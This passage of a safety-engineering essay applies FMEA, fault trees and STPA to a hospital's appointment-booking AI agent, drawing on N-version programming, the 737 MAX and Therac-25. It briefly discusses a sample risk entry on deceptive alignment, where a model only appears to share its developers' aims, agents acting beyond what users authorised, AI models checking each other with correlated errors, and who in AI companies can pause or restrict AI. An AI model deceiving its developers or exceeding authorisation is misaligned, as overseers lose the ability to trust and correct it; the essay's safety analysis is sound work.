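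Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. The researchers checked the answers against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

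Six of the programs never failed, and the rest gave the right answers on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. All the shared faults the researchers examined turned up at both universities, so the students had not simply learnt them from the same lecturer.

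*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications. If so, writing specifications more carefully might fix the problem. But Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

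The result caused a long and bad-tempered dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed a proper development process. They said it had used classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing, and that their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They could find no sign that the latest UCLA study had tested for independence. That study had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. The UCLA specification had also told programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for variety.

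A NASA project provided the best evidence in the dispute. Four universities produced 20 programs with a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and a team that included one of the critics ran them on 921,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson say that *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reported that work, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Small changes to the working methods probably wouldn't have helped, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly affect the faults behind correlated failures.

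Knight and Leveson seem to have been right on the main point, though people often remember their result as stronger than it was. They tested one small program and never claimed that redundancy was useless. In their tests, a single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a group of three that voted on the answer failed about 40 times. Voting therefore made the system roughly 17 times more reliable, which may well be worth paying for. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected an improvement of several hundred times.

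### When one AI model checks another

The hospital might find the nurse too expensive and have a second AI model check the letters instead. The students were different people, whereas two copies of one model have the same training and much the same weaknesses. Even models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages, and developers train them in similar ways.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures what this does to a group of AI agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent forecasters. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), they are worth about

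N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For ten agents this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the group was worse, but nine extra agents brought no visible benefit.

Different companies' models also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate the similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so an outcome that surprises every model pushes all their errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1. The models had probably also seen some of the answers in training.

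*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general objection. To say that two models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much they should agree. The simplest baseline uses only their accuracy. If one model is right with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

But some questions are harder than others, and good models will tend to miss the same hard ones. A researcher who accounts for difficulty may find much less unexplained agreement. The result also depends on which models and questions the researcher compares.

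This is a good objection to claims that AI models think alike, but it doesn't help the hospital. If a letter is so confusing that any reader would misread it, the second model will too, and the patient will wait just as long. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, that it doesn't matter to someone using the system why two versions fail together. Difficulty is itself a common cause of failure, so the fault tree should use the probability that the checker fails on letters the agent has misread, whatever the reason.

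Buying the second model from another company may lower that probability, but the hospital shouldn't assume so. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and concludes that the provider's name is a weak guide to independence. It recommends measuring how the models behave and comparing the results with the failure that matters.

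For the hospital, that means collecting letters that the agent has misclassified and giving them to the checker. If the agent gets 1% of urgent letters wrong, the hospital needs about 10,000 urgent letters to find 100 mistakes. The forecasting results can't replace this test, because a checker that sees the agent's answer may just agree with it.

An easier approach is to give the checker different evidence. Family doctors could tick a priority box on a form, and a few lines of ordinary code could compare the box with the booking. That code would have its own faults, but a confusing paragraph wouldn't mislead it.

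### Failure lists for AI

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods to AI, in one case by analysing how developers make the model instead of the finished product. Boston and colleagues mention recent work that applies FMEA to the machine-learning pipeline, the series of steps from collecting data to training. The car industry does something similar for its production lines, where a failure mode might be fitting the wrong drill bit. Each row of the worksheet covers one step. In the labelling step, a worker might mark "see within two weeks" as routine in a thousand training letters, and the trained model would then repeat the mistake at every hospital that used it.

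This works because the steps are separate, even if the contents of the model are not. A useful row about the model itself is harder to write. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry in which the component is the "alignment mechanism", such as training on human ratings of the model's answers. The failure mode is that "deceptive alignment occurs", meaning the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is training that rewards answers that trick the reviewers, and the effect is harmful actions that nobody asked for. The severity rating is catastrophic and the occurrence rating is "low but non-zero".

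The entry names a serious worry and a plausible cause, but "low but non-zero" describes almost anything, and the row lists no steps between a hidden property of the model and damage in the world where someone could catch the problem. An analyst who had to fill in the detection column would learn more. The row seems to be an example of what Khlaaf has criticised AI researchers for, which is borrowing FMEA and similar techniques without the context that makes them useful, including when in a project engineers apply them and what the results are supposed to cover.

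Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a fuller version that they call AI-FMEA. They sort failures into four levels:

1. A technical component fails, as when a model invents a fact or a database connection breaks.
2. The agent's working loop fails. It picks the wrong tool, trusts an old memory or keeps retrying.
3. The agent's conduct goes beyond what its users authorised.
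4. A network of agents, or the organisation around it, lets errors spread.

Pan and colleagues' table lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls. One is drift, a gradual change in the material the system receives. At the hospital, this could happen if a group of family doctors adopted a new letter template. Staff could catch the problem by regularly testing the agent on a few letters to which they already know the answer. The warning signs are the most useful column because the hospital can monitor them. Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents without evidence that the agents fail independently.

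The table has no ranks, so it avoids the problem with the risk priority number but doesn't show what to fix first. There is also little evidence yet that AI-FMEA works. The paper's three case studies cover self-driving cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of perception errors, and none applies the method to an agent that uses tools.

Other researchers have started from failures that have already happened. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues went through public bug reports and repairs from 40 open-source projects for building AI agents. They filtered these down to 13,602, partly with an AI model, then studied a sample of 385 by hand and found 34 types of fault in four groups.

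| Group | Faults | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent that did not stop, because its stopping rule was wrong |
| Context and memory | 67 | Projects that would not download because a filename was in Cyrillic |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | A database connection that broke because of a wrong file path |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A deletion that went wrong without the system reporting an error |

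These counts add up to 370, not 385, so small differences between them don't mean much, but the largest group is clearly ordinary software trouble. The most common root cause, at 28%, was one component sending data in a form that another wasn't designed to accept. The next, at 22%, was changes in outside software that the project relied on. This is encouraging for the classical methods, since an engineer from the 1980s could have written a worksheet row for most of these faults.

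But we can learn little from the sample about how often agents make bad decisions. It contains faults that developers noticed and repaired, and 234 of the 385 came from frameworks, the toolkits people use to build agents, while only 37 came from finished applications. If an agent reads an urgent letter as routine, the software doesn't crash and there may be no line of code to repair. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, 84% said the list covered the faults they had met. Some of the suggested additions concerned "semantic failures", in which the output has the right form but the wrong meaning, and these are the failures most dangerous to the hospital.

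### Whether the parts can be separated

All these methods assume that an analyst can divide a system into parts, work out how each part fails, and combine the results. This works for some of the appointment system, because the database, the calendar and the text-message service are separate programs that engineers can test separately.

The model uses the same enormous set of numbers to read the priority, choose the clinic and decide what to do when a patient asks to move an appointment. Nobody can therefore take out the piece that handles priorities and list its failure modes. The hospital's worksheet instead gives each function a row, whichever part performs it. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but the rows are not independent. When the developer replaces the model, the occurrence rank in every row that depends on it may change at once, and the assumption that only one thing fails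 at a time no longer holds.

Shah and colleagues traced many faults to the boundaries between components that change separately, and Syed and colleagues note that agents' failures often cross from one module to another. This is a reason to analyse an agent with HAZOP rather than a list of components, since HAZOP's guide words apply to whatever crosses a boundary. The hospital could study the letters going into the model and the bookings coming out without knowing what happens inside.

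Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed, so a worksheet of component failures would have no row for this accident.

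## Accidents in which no part breaks

Engineers knew about such accidents long before language models. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for safety analysts, describe one that happened on the Washington state ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the devices disabled all the rental cars on board. Nobody could drive ashore until enough tow trucks arrived, and the ferries came to a standstill, although the cars, the devices and the ferries had all worked as intended.

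Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the N-version experiment with John Knight, argues that in software accidents, each part often meets its specification and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that landed on a very wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so software locks them until the aircraft has landed. According to Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, the software required a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. The wheels slid on the water, and these conditions were not met. The pilots couldn't override the lock. The reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire.

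The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in a similar way. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This wasn't in the requirements. The programmers had started the landing check early to even out the load on the processor, so the software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

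One can fairly say that the specification failed in these cases, and Leveson would agree, since she blames flawed system design. Distinguishing a flawed specification from a broken part still matters for prevention. Better wheel sensors or a second copy of the software would not have stopped the A320 any sooner, because the sensors measured the wheels correctly and the second copy would have applied the same rule.

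### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and Thomas accept that analysing a system part by part, as FMEA and fault trees do, works when the parts act independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. Software makes it easy to connect every part to every other, and the conditions often don't hold in systems connected that way.

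Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller (a person, a program or an organisation) enforces the constraints by giving commands and receiving feedback on their effects. It chooses each command using a process model, its representation of what it controls. The process model in the A320's software was wrong because its data indicated that the aircraft was in flight when it was on the runway.

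In a less serious example, the brake pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this. Without the dip, pilots couldn't feel that they had stopped, so they braked longer and harder. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software, rather than the more obvious options of strengthening the pedals or reprimanding the pilots.

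Leveson interprets control broadly, to include interlocks and backup parts as well as maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and an organisation's culture. Her model still treats component failure as a cause of accidents, as one of several ways control can be inadequate.

### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one place spreads fast and leaves no slack in which to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are, because several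 small failures will combine in a way nobody expected. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device brings new interactions. He thought society should abandon nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found constant training, people who checked each other's work, and managers who did not punish staff for reporting their own mistakes. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who saw a problem could stop a landing. The researchers called these "high-reliability organisations" and took them as evidence that good organisation can make up for a hazardous technology.

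Each school is partly right. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. The record contained no accidental nuclear detonations, as the Berkeley group might have predicted, but it contained so many alarming near misses that Sagan sided mostly with Perrow. Leveson and several colleagues later criticised both schools for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. Her own position is between the two. She thinks designers can prevent many of Perrow's accidents, but only if they deliberately design the controls and feedback instead of relying only on a careful workforce.

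The hospital has tightened what Perrow calls coupling, probably without meaning to. A clerk who moves a clinic's appointments by hand needs an afternoon, and may notice by the tenth patient that something is wrong. The agent can move forty patients in a minute, and forty text messages go out at once. The hospital could loosen the coupling again by holding the messages for an hour, if somebody checks them in that time.

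### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor broke or misread and sent false data, but the function that pushed the aircraft down worked as Boeing had specified.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise too readily. Boeing added an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, and only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) were high. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees.

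In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time, about four times as far as before. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition. From then on, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. Aviation engineers classify such hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that Boeing had classified this one as major in normal flight. The process required an FMEA and a fault tree only for the two worse categories, so Boeing did not have to do either.

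The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and begin to correct it within about three seconds. The NTSB, in a safety recommendation report of September 2019, found that Boeing's simulator tests of its assessment had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake and produces warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews on the accident flights had to make sense of all of these together, and did not react as Boeing had assumed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had already taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020).

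On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, starting again after the pilots had corrected it. The software was acting on a false angle-of-attack reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the pilots didn't know it was there. In Leveson's terms, two controllers were commanding the same stabiliser with different models of the aircraft.

A better method might have caught this. An analyst following Leveson and Thomas records a dangerous command even when a safeguard is supposed to deal with it, so expecting pilots to react would not have justified leaving MCAS out of the analysis. But someone would still have had to repeat the analysis when the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. They would also have had to question the assumption that pilots would react within three seconds, because an analyst can make a wrong assumption about people with any method.

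### The four steps on the hospital agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure Leveson built on STAMP. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of control loops, find the commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone or something would give them.

The hospital has already listed its losses, which were harm from late treatment, ruined records and leaked medical information. It now needs hazards for the system as a whole:

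- H1: An urgent patient waits longer than the doctor's priority allows.
- H2: The appointments in the database differ from the ones that patients and clinic staff know about.
- H3: A message containing private medical details goes to the wrong person.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component. "The agent misreads a letter" is a possible cause of H1, and an analyst who starts there may never consider the other causes. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The agent makes an unsafe booking", for example, doesn't give the analyst anything to look for.

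The analyst rewrites each hazard as a constraint that forbids it. For example, an urgent patient must not wait longer than the doctor's priority allows. The analyst adds a second constraint in case the first fails. If an urgent patient is overdue, a member of staff must find out within one working day.

The control structure comes next. Engineers usually draw it as a diagram with the most senior controller at the top, commands going down and feedback coming up. A table can hold the same information.

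| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it gets | What it takes to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient manager | Sets the booking rules | A monthly report of average waits | The rules get urgent patients seen in time |
| Nurse | Corrects a priority that the agent has misread | Letters that the agent has classed as routine | An urgent patient stays urgent |
| Agent | Creates, moves and cancels appointments | Clinic calendars and replies from the database | The calendars are up to date |

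Listing an instruction in this structure doesn't mean it will be followed. Staff may ignore the manager's rules, and the database may reject a booking. The table already shows a gap, though, because the manager can't tell from a monthly average that one patient has waited too long.

In the third step, the analyst examines each command in turn. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe, and for each one the analyst has to state the context. The context matters because a command such as moving an appointment is usually harmless. If it were always dangerous, the hospital would not have let the agent do it.

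| How "move appointment" is unsafe | Context at the hospital | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The consultant is on leave that day and an urgent patient is still on the list | H1 |
| The agent gives it | The new slot is later than the doctor's priority allows | H1 |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent gives up the old slot before it has secured a new one, and another patient takes both | H1 |
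| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent is moving a clinic of 40 patients and stops after 25, although staff have cancelled the clinic | H2 |

The last row, on duration, applies only to commands that take time. A single move happens at once and can't stop too soon, but moving a whole clinic takes time and can. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) gives a similar example from software releases. Google introduces or withdraws a new version in stages, so an engineer who stops a withdrawal too early leaves some users on the faulty version.

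In the final step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Thomas and colleagues divide them into four classes:

- The controller has correct feedback but still gives the wrong command.
- The feedback is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller gives the right command, but it doesn't arrive.
- The command arrives, but the thing it is meant to control doesn't respond.

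In one scenario, the agent moves an urgent patient to a slot that is too late. On Monday morning a consultant calls in sick, and the agent has to move everyone in Thursday's clinic. It follows the booking rules and gives each patient the next free slot. One of the patients has a lump that her doctor wants examined within two weeks, but the next free slot is nine weeks away.

The nurse could have prevented this, but she believes that urgent patients keep their priority when the agent moves them, a natural assumption since they keep it when the agent first books them. She also reads only the letters that the agent has classed as routine, so she never sees this one, which the agent correctly classed as urgent. The patient gets a text message with the new date and assumes that someone at the hospital has thought about it. The manager's next report shows that every referral has an appointment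 and that the average wait has hardly changed.

The agent followed its rule, the database stored the change, and the nurse read every letter she was given, but nobody found out about the delay. The nurse's check was a response to one failure listed in the failure worksheet, and it works well against that failure. A good FMEA team might also have found this scenario if it had thought to ask what happens to the priority after the first booking. STPA makes that question harder to miss because the analyst must examine every command and ask how each controller would learn of the result.

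The repairs take little work. The hospital can forbid the agent to move an urgent patient past the doctor's deadline without a clerk's agreement. It can also use a few lines of ordinary code to list, each morning, all the urgent patients whose appointments fall too late. The list would also catch delays caused by a misread letter or a clerk's typing error.

### What Google found

The largest published use of STPA on ordinary software comes from Google. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that resembles the hospital's scenario. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources. A program called the rightsizer compares the quota with what the service uses, and reduces the quota if the service regularly uses less.

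The rightsizer received far too low a figure for one critical service and, as designed, calculated a new quota from it. Google had foreseen that a reduction might be wrong, so the system held each one for several weeks to give people time to object. But it did not tell anyone that a reduction was pending. After the delay, the system lowered the quota, and a significant outage followed.

Engineers had put a lot of effort into calculating quotas and much less into the measurements used in the calculation, according to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, who have since seen the same imbalance in other systems. The case also points to a risk in my suggestion to delay the hospital's text messages, because the extra time is useless if nobody knows there is something to check.

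Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google has used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. But the outage they describe in detail had already happened, and it is much easier to recognise the relevant scenario when you know the outcome.

Later claims are stronger evidence because the analysis was done in advance, not in hindsight. Thomas and colleagues say that STPA found seven critical flaws in 26 engineer hours, in a design that Google had already approved and was ready to release. They add that several analyses identified the flaw behind a major outage weeks before it occurred. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss mention hundreds of scenarios, and Google has not said how many of them would never have mattered. The figures also come from the method's advocates, one of whom helped to write its handbook.

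### A controlled comparison

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. An independent experiment supports part of this.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. They asked the students to list safety requirements for the software in three systems: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, on a different system each time. The students had little previous experience of safety analysis. They received two hours of training in each method and had up to two hours to apply it.

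| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the requirements found | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Average share of the types of requirement found | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The students found more with STPA than with FMEA but took longer, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. By these averages, they found slightly more requirements per minute with STPA, but slightly fewer types.

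The scores mean less than they seem to, however. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the correct answers that someone found, but they had no independent list of correct answers. They divided the number of requirements from each method by the number from all the methods, and the three scores add up to exactly 1. A method could therefore score higher by listing more requirements, whether or not the extra ones would prevent an accident. Their scheme for sorting requirements into types may also have favoured STPA, because it came partly from Leveson's own book. Each group handed in one joint report per task, so the comparison is based on nine reports.

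The result still makes it unlikely that STPA has an advantage only when its inventors use it. But an experiment with students can't show how many accidents the method prevents.

### Applying STPA to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made the general case for this approach in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which adapts Leveson's lessons to AI. He argues that no choice about a model or algorithm can by itself make an AI system safe, because harm also depends on where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. In the hospital scenario, for example, a better language model would have moved the patient to the same slot, because the rule required it.

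Dobbe then helped to test the idea. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems with very different models:

- a linear regression, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis
- a reinforcement learning program, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each one
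- image generators that artists use to draft storyboards for videos

Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over, but that analysts needed more guidance on how opaque an AI model is, how much it does on its own, and how varied its output can be. They collected this guidance in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The changes depend on the kind of model. A doctor can see which measurements raised the sepsis score, but nobody can tell from the numbers inside an image generator why it produced a particular picture. An insulin pump has essentially one command, a dose, while an image generator can produce almost any picture, so "gives the wrong output" is too broad to be useful without more detail.

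The losses are also harder to agree on. Everyone wants to avoid a plane crash, but artists, software companies and the public may well disagree about what an image generator must never do. STPA helps somewhat by letting any stakeholder name a loss, but it can't settle the disagreement.

Rismani and colleagues report that the method helped analysts find hazards that built up from several small issues, take social causes into account, trace a harm to the people able to reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. They drew these conclusions from reflecting on their own use of the method. They had chosen projects whose developers would talk to them, and they met the insulin researchers every month for eight months. A hospital that buys a model from an outside company will not get that much access.

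Opacity is a more basic difficulty. An analyst studying automatic brakes can read the rules for choosing a command and the data those rules use. An agent built on a language model also has written instructions, but they don't fully determine what it does, and nobody can inspect how it represents the clinic. The hospital can still complete the first three steps, since these concern commands and their contexts. In the last step it can't explain every bad command, so it should assume that the agent might give any command it has access to, and should put the checks outside the model.

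*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out the further complication that an AI model can control something and also be controlled itself. The appointment agent controls the database, while the hospital controls the agent and the agent's developer controls the underlying model. The paper provides prompts to help analysts think of AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop. So far the prompts cover only a simple loop, not systems with several AI agents.

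### Who is supposed to give the command

STPA's control structures can include committees and executives as well as machines. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) uses this to examine how AI companies govern the AI agents they use internally. It models a generic company based on published safety frameworks, other public documents and legislation. For the governance part, it uses System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a relative of STPA used to find gaps in a description of a planned system.

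Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents describe technical safeguards in some detail but often don't say who is in charge. Four commands had no named owner:

- looking after the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and publishing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents

The documents also named several technical controls that enforce policies, but not the person or body that writes each policy. If nobody has that job, a series of small, reasonable exceptions can change the policy substantially without anyone deciding to change it.

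There was also a named controller that could expand the use of an AI model, but none that could reduce it. The hospital could easily make the same mistake. For example, a manager might approve the agent for a new clinic. If something looks wrong there a year later, three people might each think that one of the others can withdraw the agent.

Carlucci and colleagues note that these owners may exist inside companies without appearing in public documents. OpenAI says it pauses training when it needs to, so someone there can presumably do so. But the risk assessments and summaries correspond to legal obligations, and outsiders can't check whether someone is meeting an obligation without knowing who is responsible for it.

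### Objections to STPA

Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts using the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that depend on judgement, and say the written steps let others inspect those judgements. That is a reasonable defence, and FMEA has the same weakness, since two teams can easily rank the same failure differently. But because the results depend on the analyst, a regulator can't treat a finished STPA as a measurement. A hospital that can afford it could have two people draw the control structure separately and compare the results before going on.

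The objection that STPA takes too much labour is stronger for some companies than for others. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that analysing a very complex system takes engineer-weeks, which is little compared with the cost of a major outage at Google. A small company with no trained analyst would find it harder. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast, the company's engineers discuss adapting the pure form of STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, so even a rich company with a strong interest in the method did not adopt it unchanged.

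Claims of completeness need more scepticism. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe command are "provably complete". This seems logically right, because a command is either given or withheld, and one that is given can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But a complete set of types doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find every unsafe command of each type. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep large services running, go too far in calling STPA's output a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

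The hospital's table of controllers, for example, leaves out family doctors, who can send a second letter when a patient gets worse. If the agent receives that letter as a new referral, the patient may end up with two appointments and two priorities. Analysts would miss this problem in the last two steps, however careful they were, because the control structure doesn't include the family doctor.

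STPA also gives no likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas leave them out on purpose because they think software and people don't fail at random the way worn parts do. They ask what could happen in the worst conditions, not what usually happens. This protects the analyst from the mistake in the 737 MAX assessment, where an optimistic assumption about pilots lowered a hazard's rating, so the hazard received less analysis.

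But the hospital may finish with sixty scenarios and enough money to deal with ten. It can trace each scenario to a loss and start with those that could kill someone, and it can make the cheap repairs straight away. It will then have to choose between, say, a second nurse and a better link to the clinic calendars. Both would prevent late diagnoses, and the hospital can't tell from the STPA which would prevent more.

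## Whether failure rates can be known

The hospital could choose between a second nurse and a better calendar link if it knew how often each kind of failure happened. Engineers get these rates for pumps and resistors by running many of them and counting the breakdowns. Failure rates for software are harder to get. In the 1980s, the maker of a radiotherapy machine put rates for computer faults into its safety analysis without explaining where they came from.

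### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. Making X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, so the machine was dangerous if it fired with the wrong equipment in the beam's path. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted the earlier Therac-20 with separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but on the Therac-25 it relied on software for much of that protection.

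*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) draws on lawsuits and government records. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven Therac-25 machines gave six massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that he had burned her. He replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm.

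AECL drew up a fault tree in March 1983 that left out any remaining programming errors, on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them. The tree had boxes for computer faults, but these apparently covered only hardware. AECL assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and four in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

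According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the analysts assumed that the software had no design problems because much of it came from earlier machines that had run for years without detectable errors. But one of those machines, the Therac-20, contained the software error that Leveson and Turner link to two overdoses in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks had prevented injuries, so nobody noticed the error. The good record was evidence that the interlocks worked, and AECL had left many of them off the Therac-25.

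After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and told hospitals that the new one was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Three months later, a modified machine overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

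### What a failure rate means for software

Software doesn't wear out as a pump does, and its faults are present from the first day. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software is, in this sense, either correct or incorrect. But inputs from the outside world determine when a fault shows, and nobody can fully predict their order, so failures occur somewhat at random.

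The Therac-25's software let several tasks use the same memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on timing. Other Therac-25s had been running since 1983, apparently without incident.

A program's failure rate depends on how people use it as well as on the program itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

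Debugging has diminishing returns because testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and repairing the rarer ones removes a smaller share of the failures. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### What a clean test record proves

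Suppose a system fails on each task with the same unknown probability p, and that failing on one task doesn't affect the next. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

To put an upper limit on p, we look for the value at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

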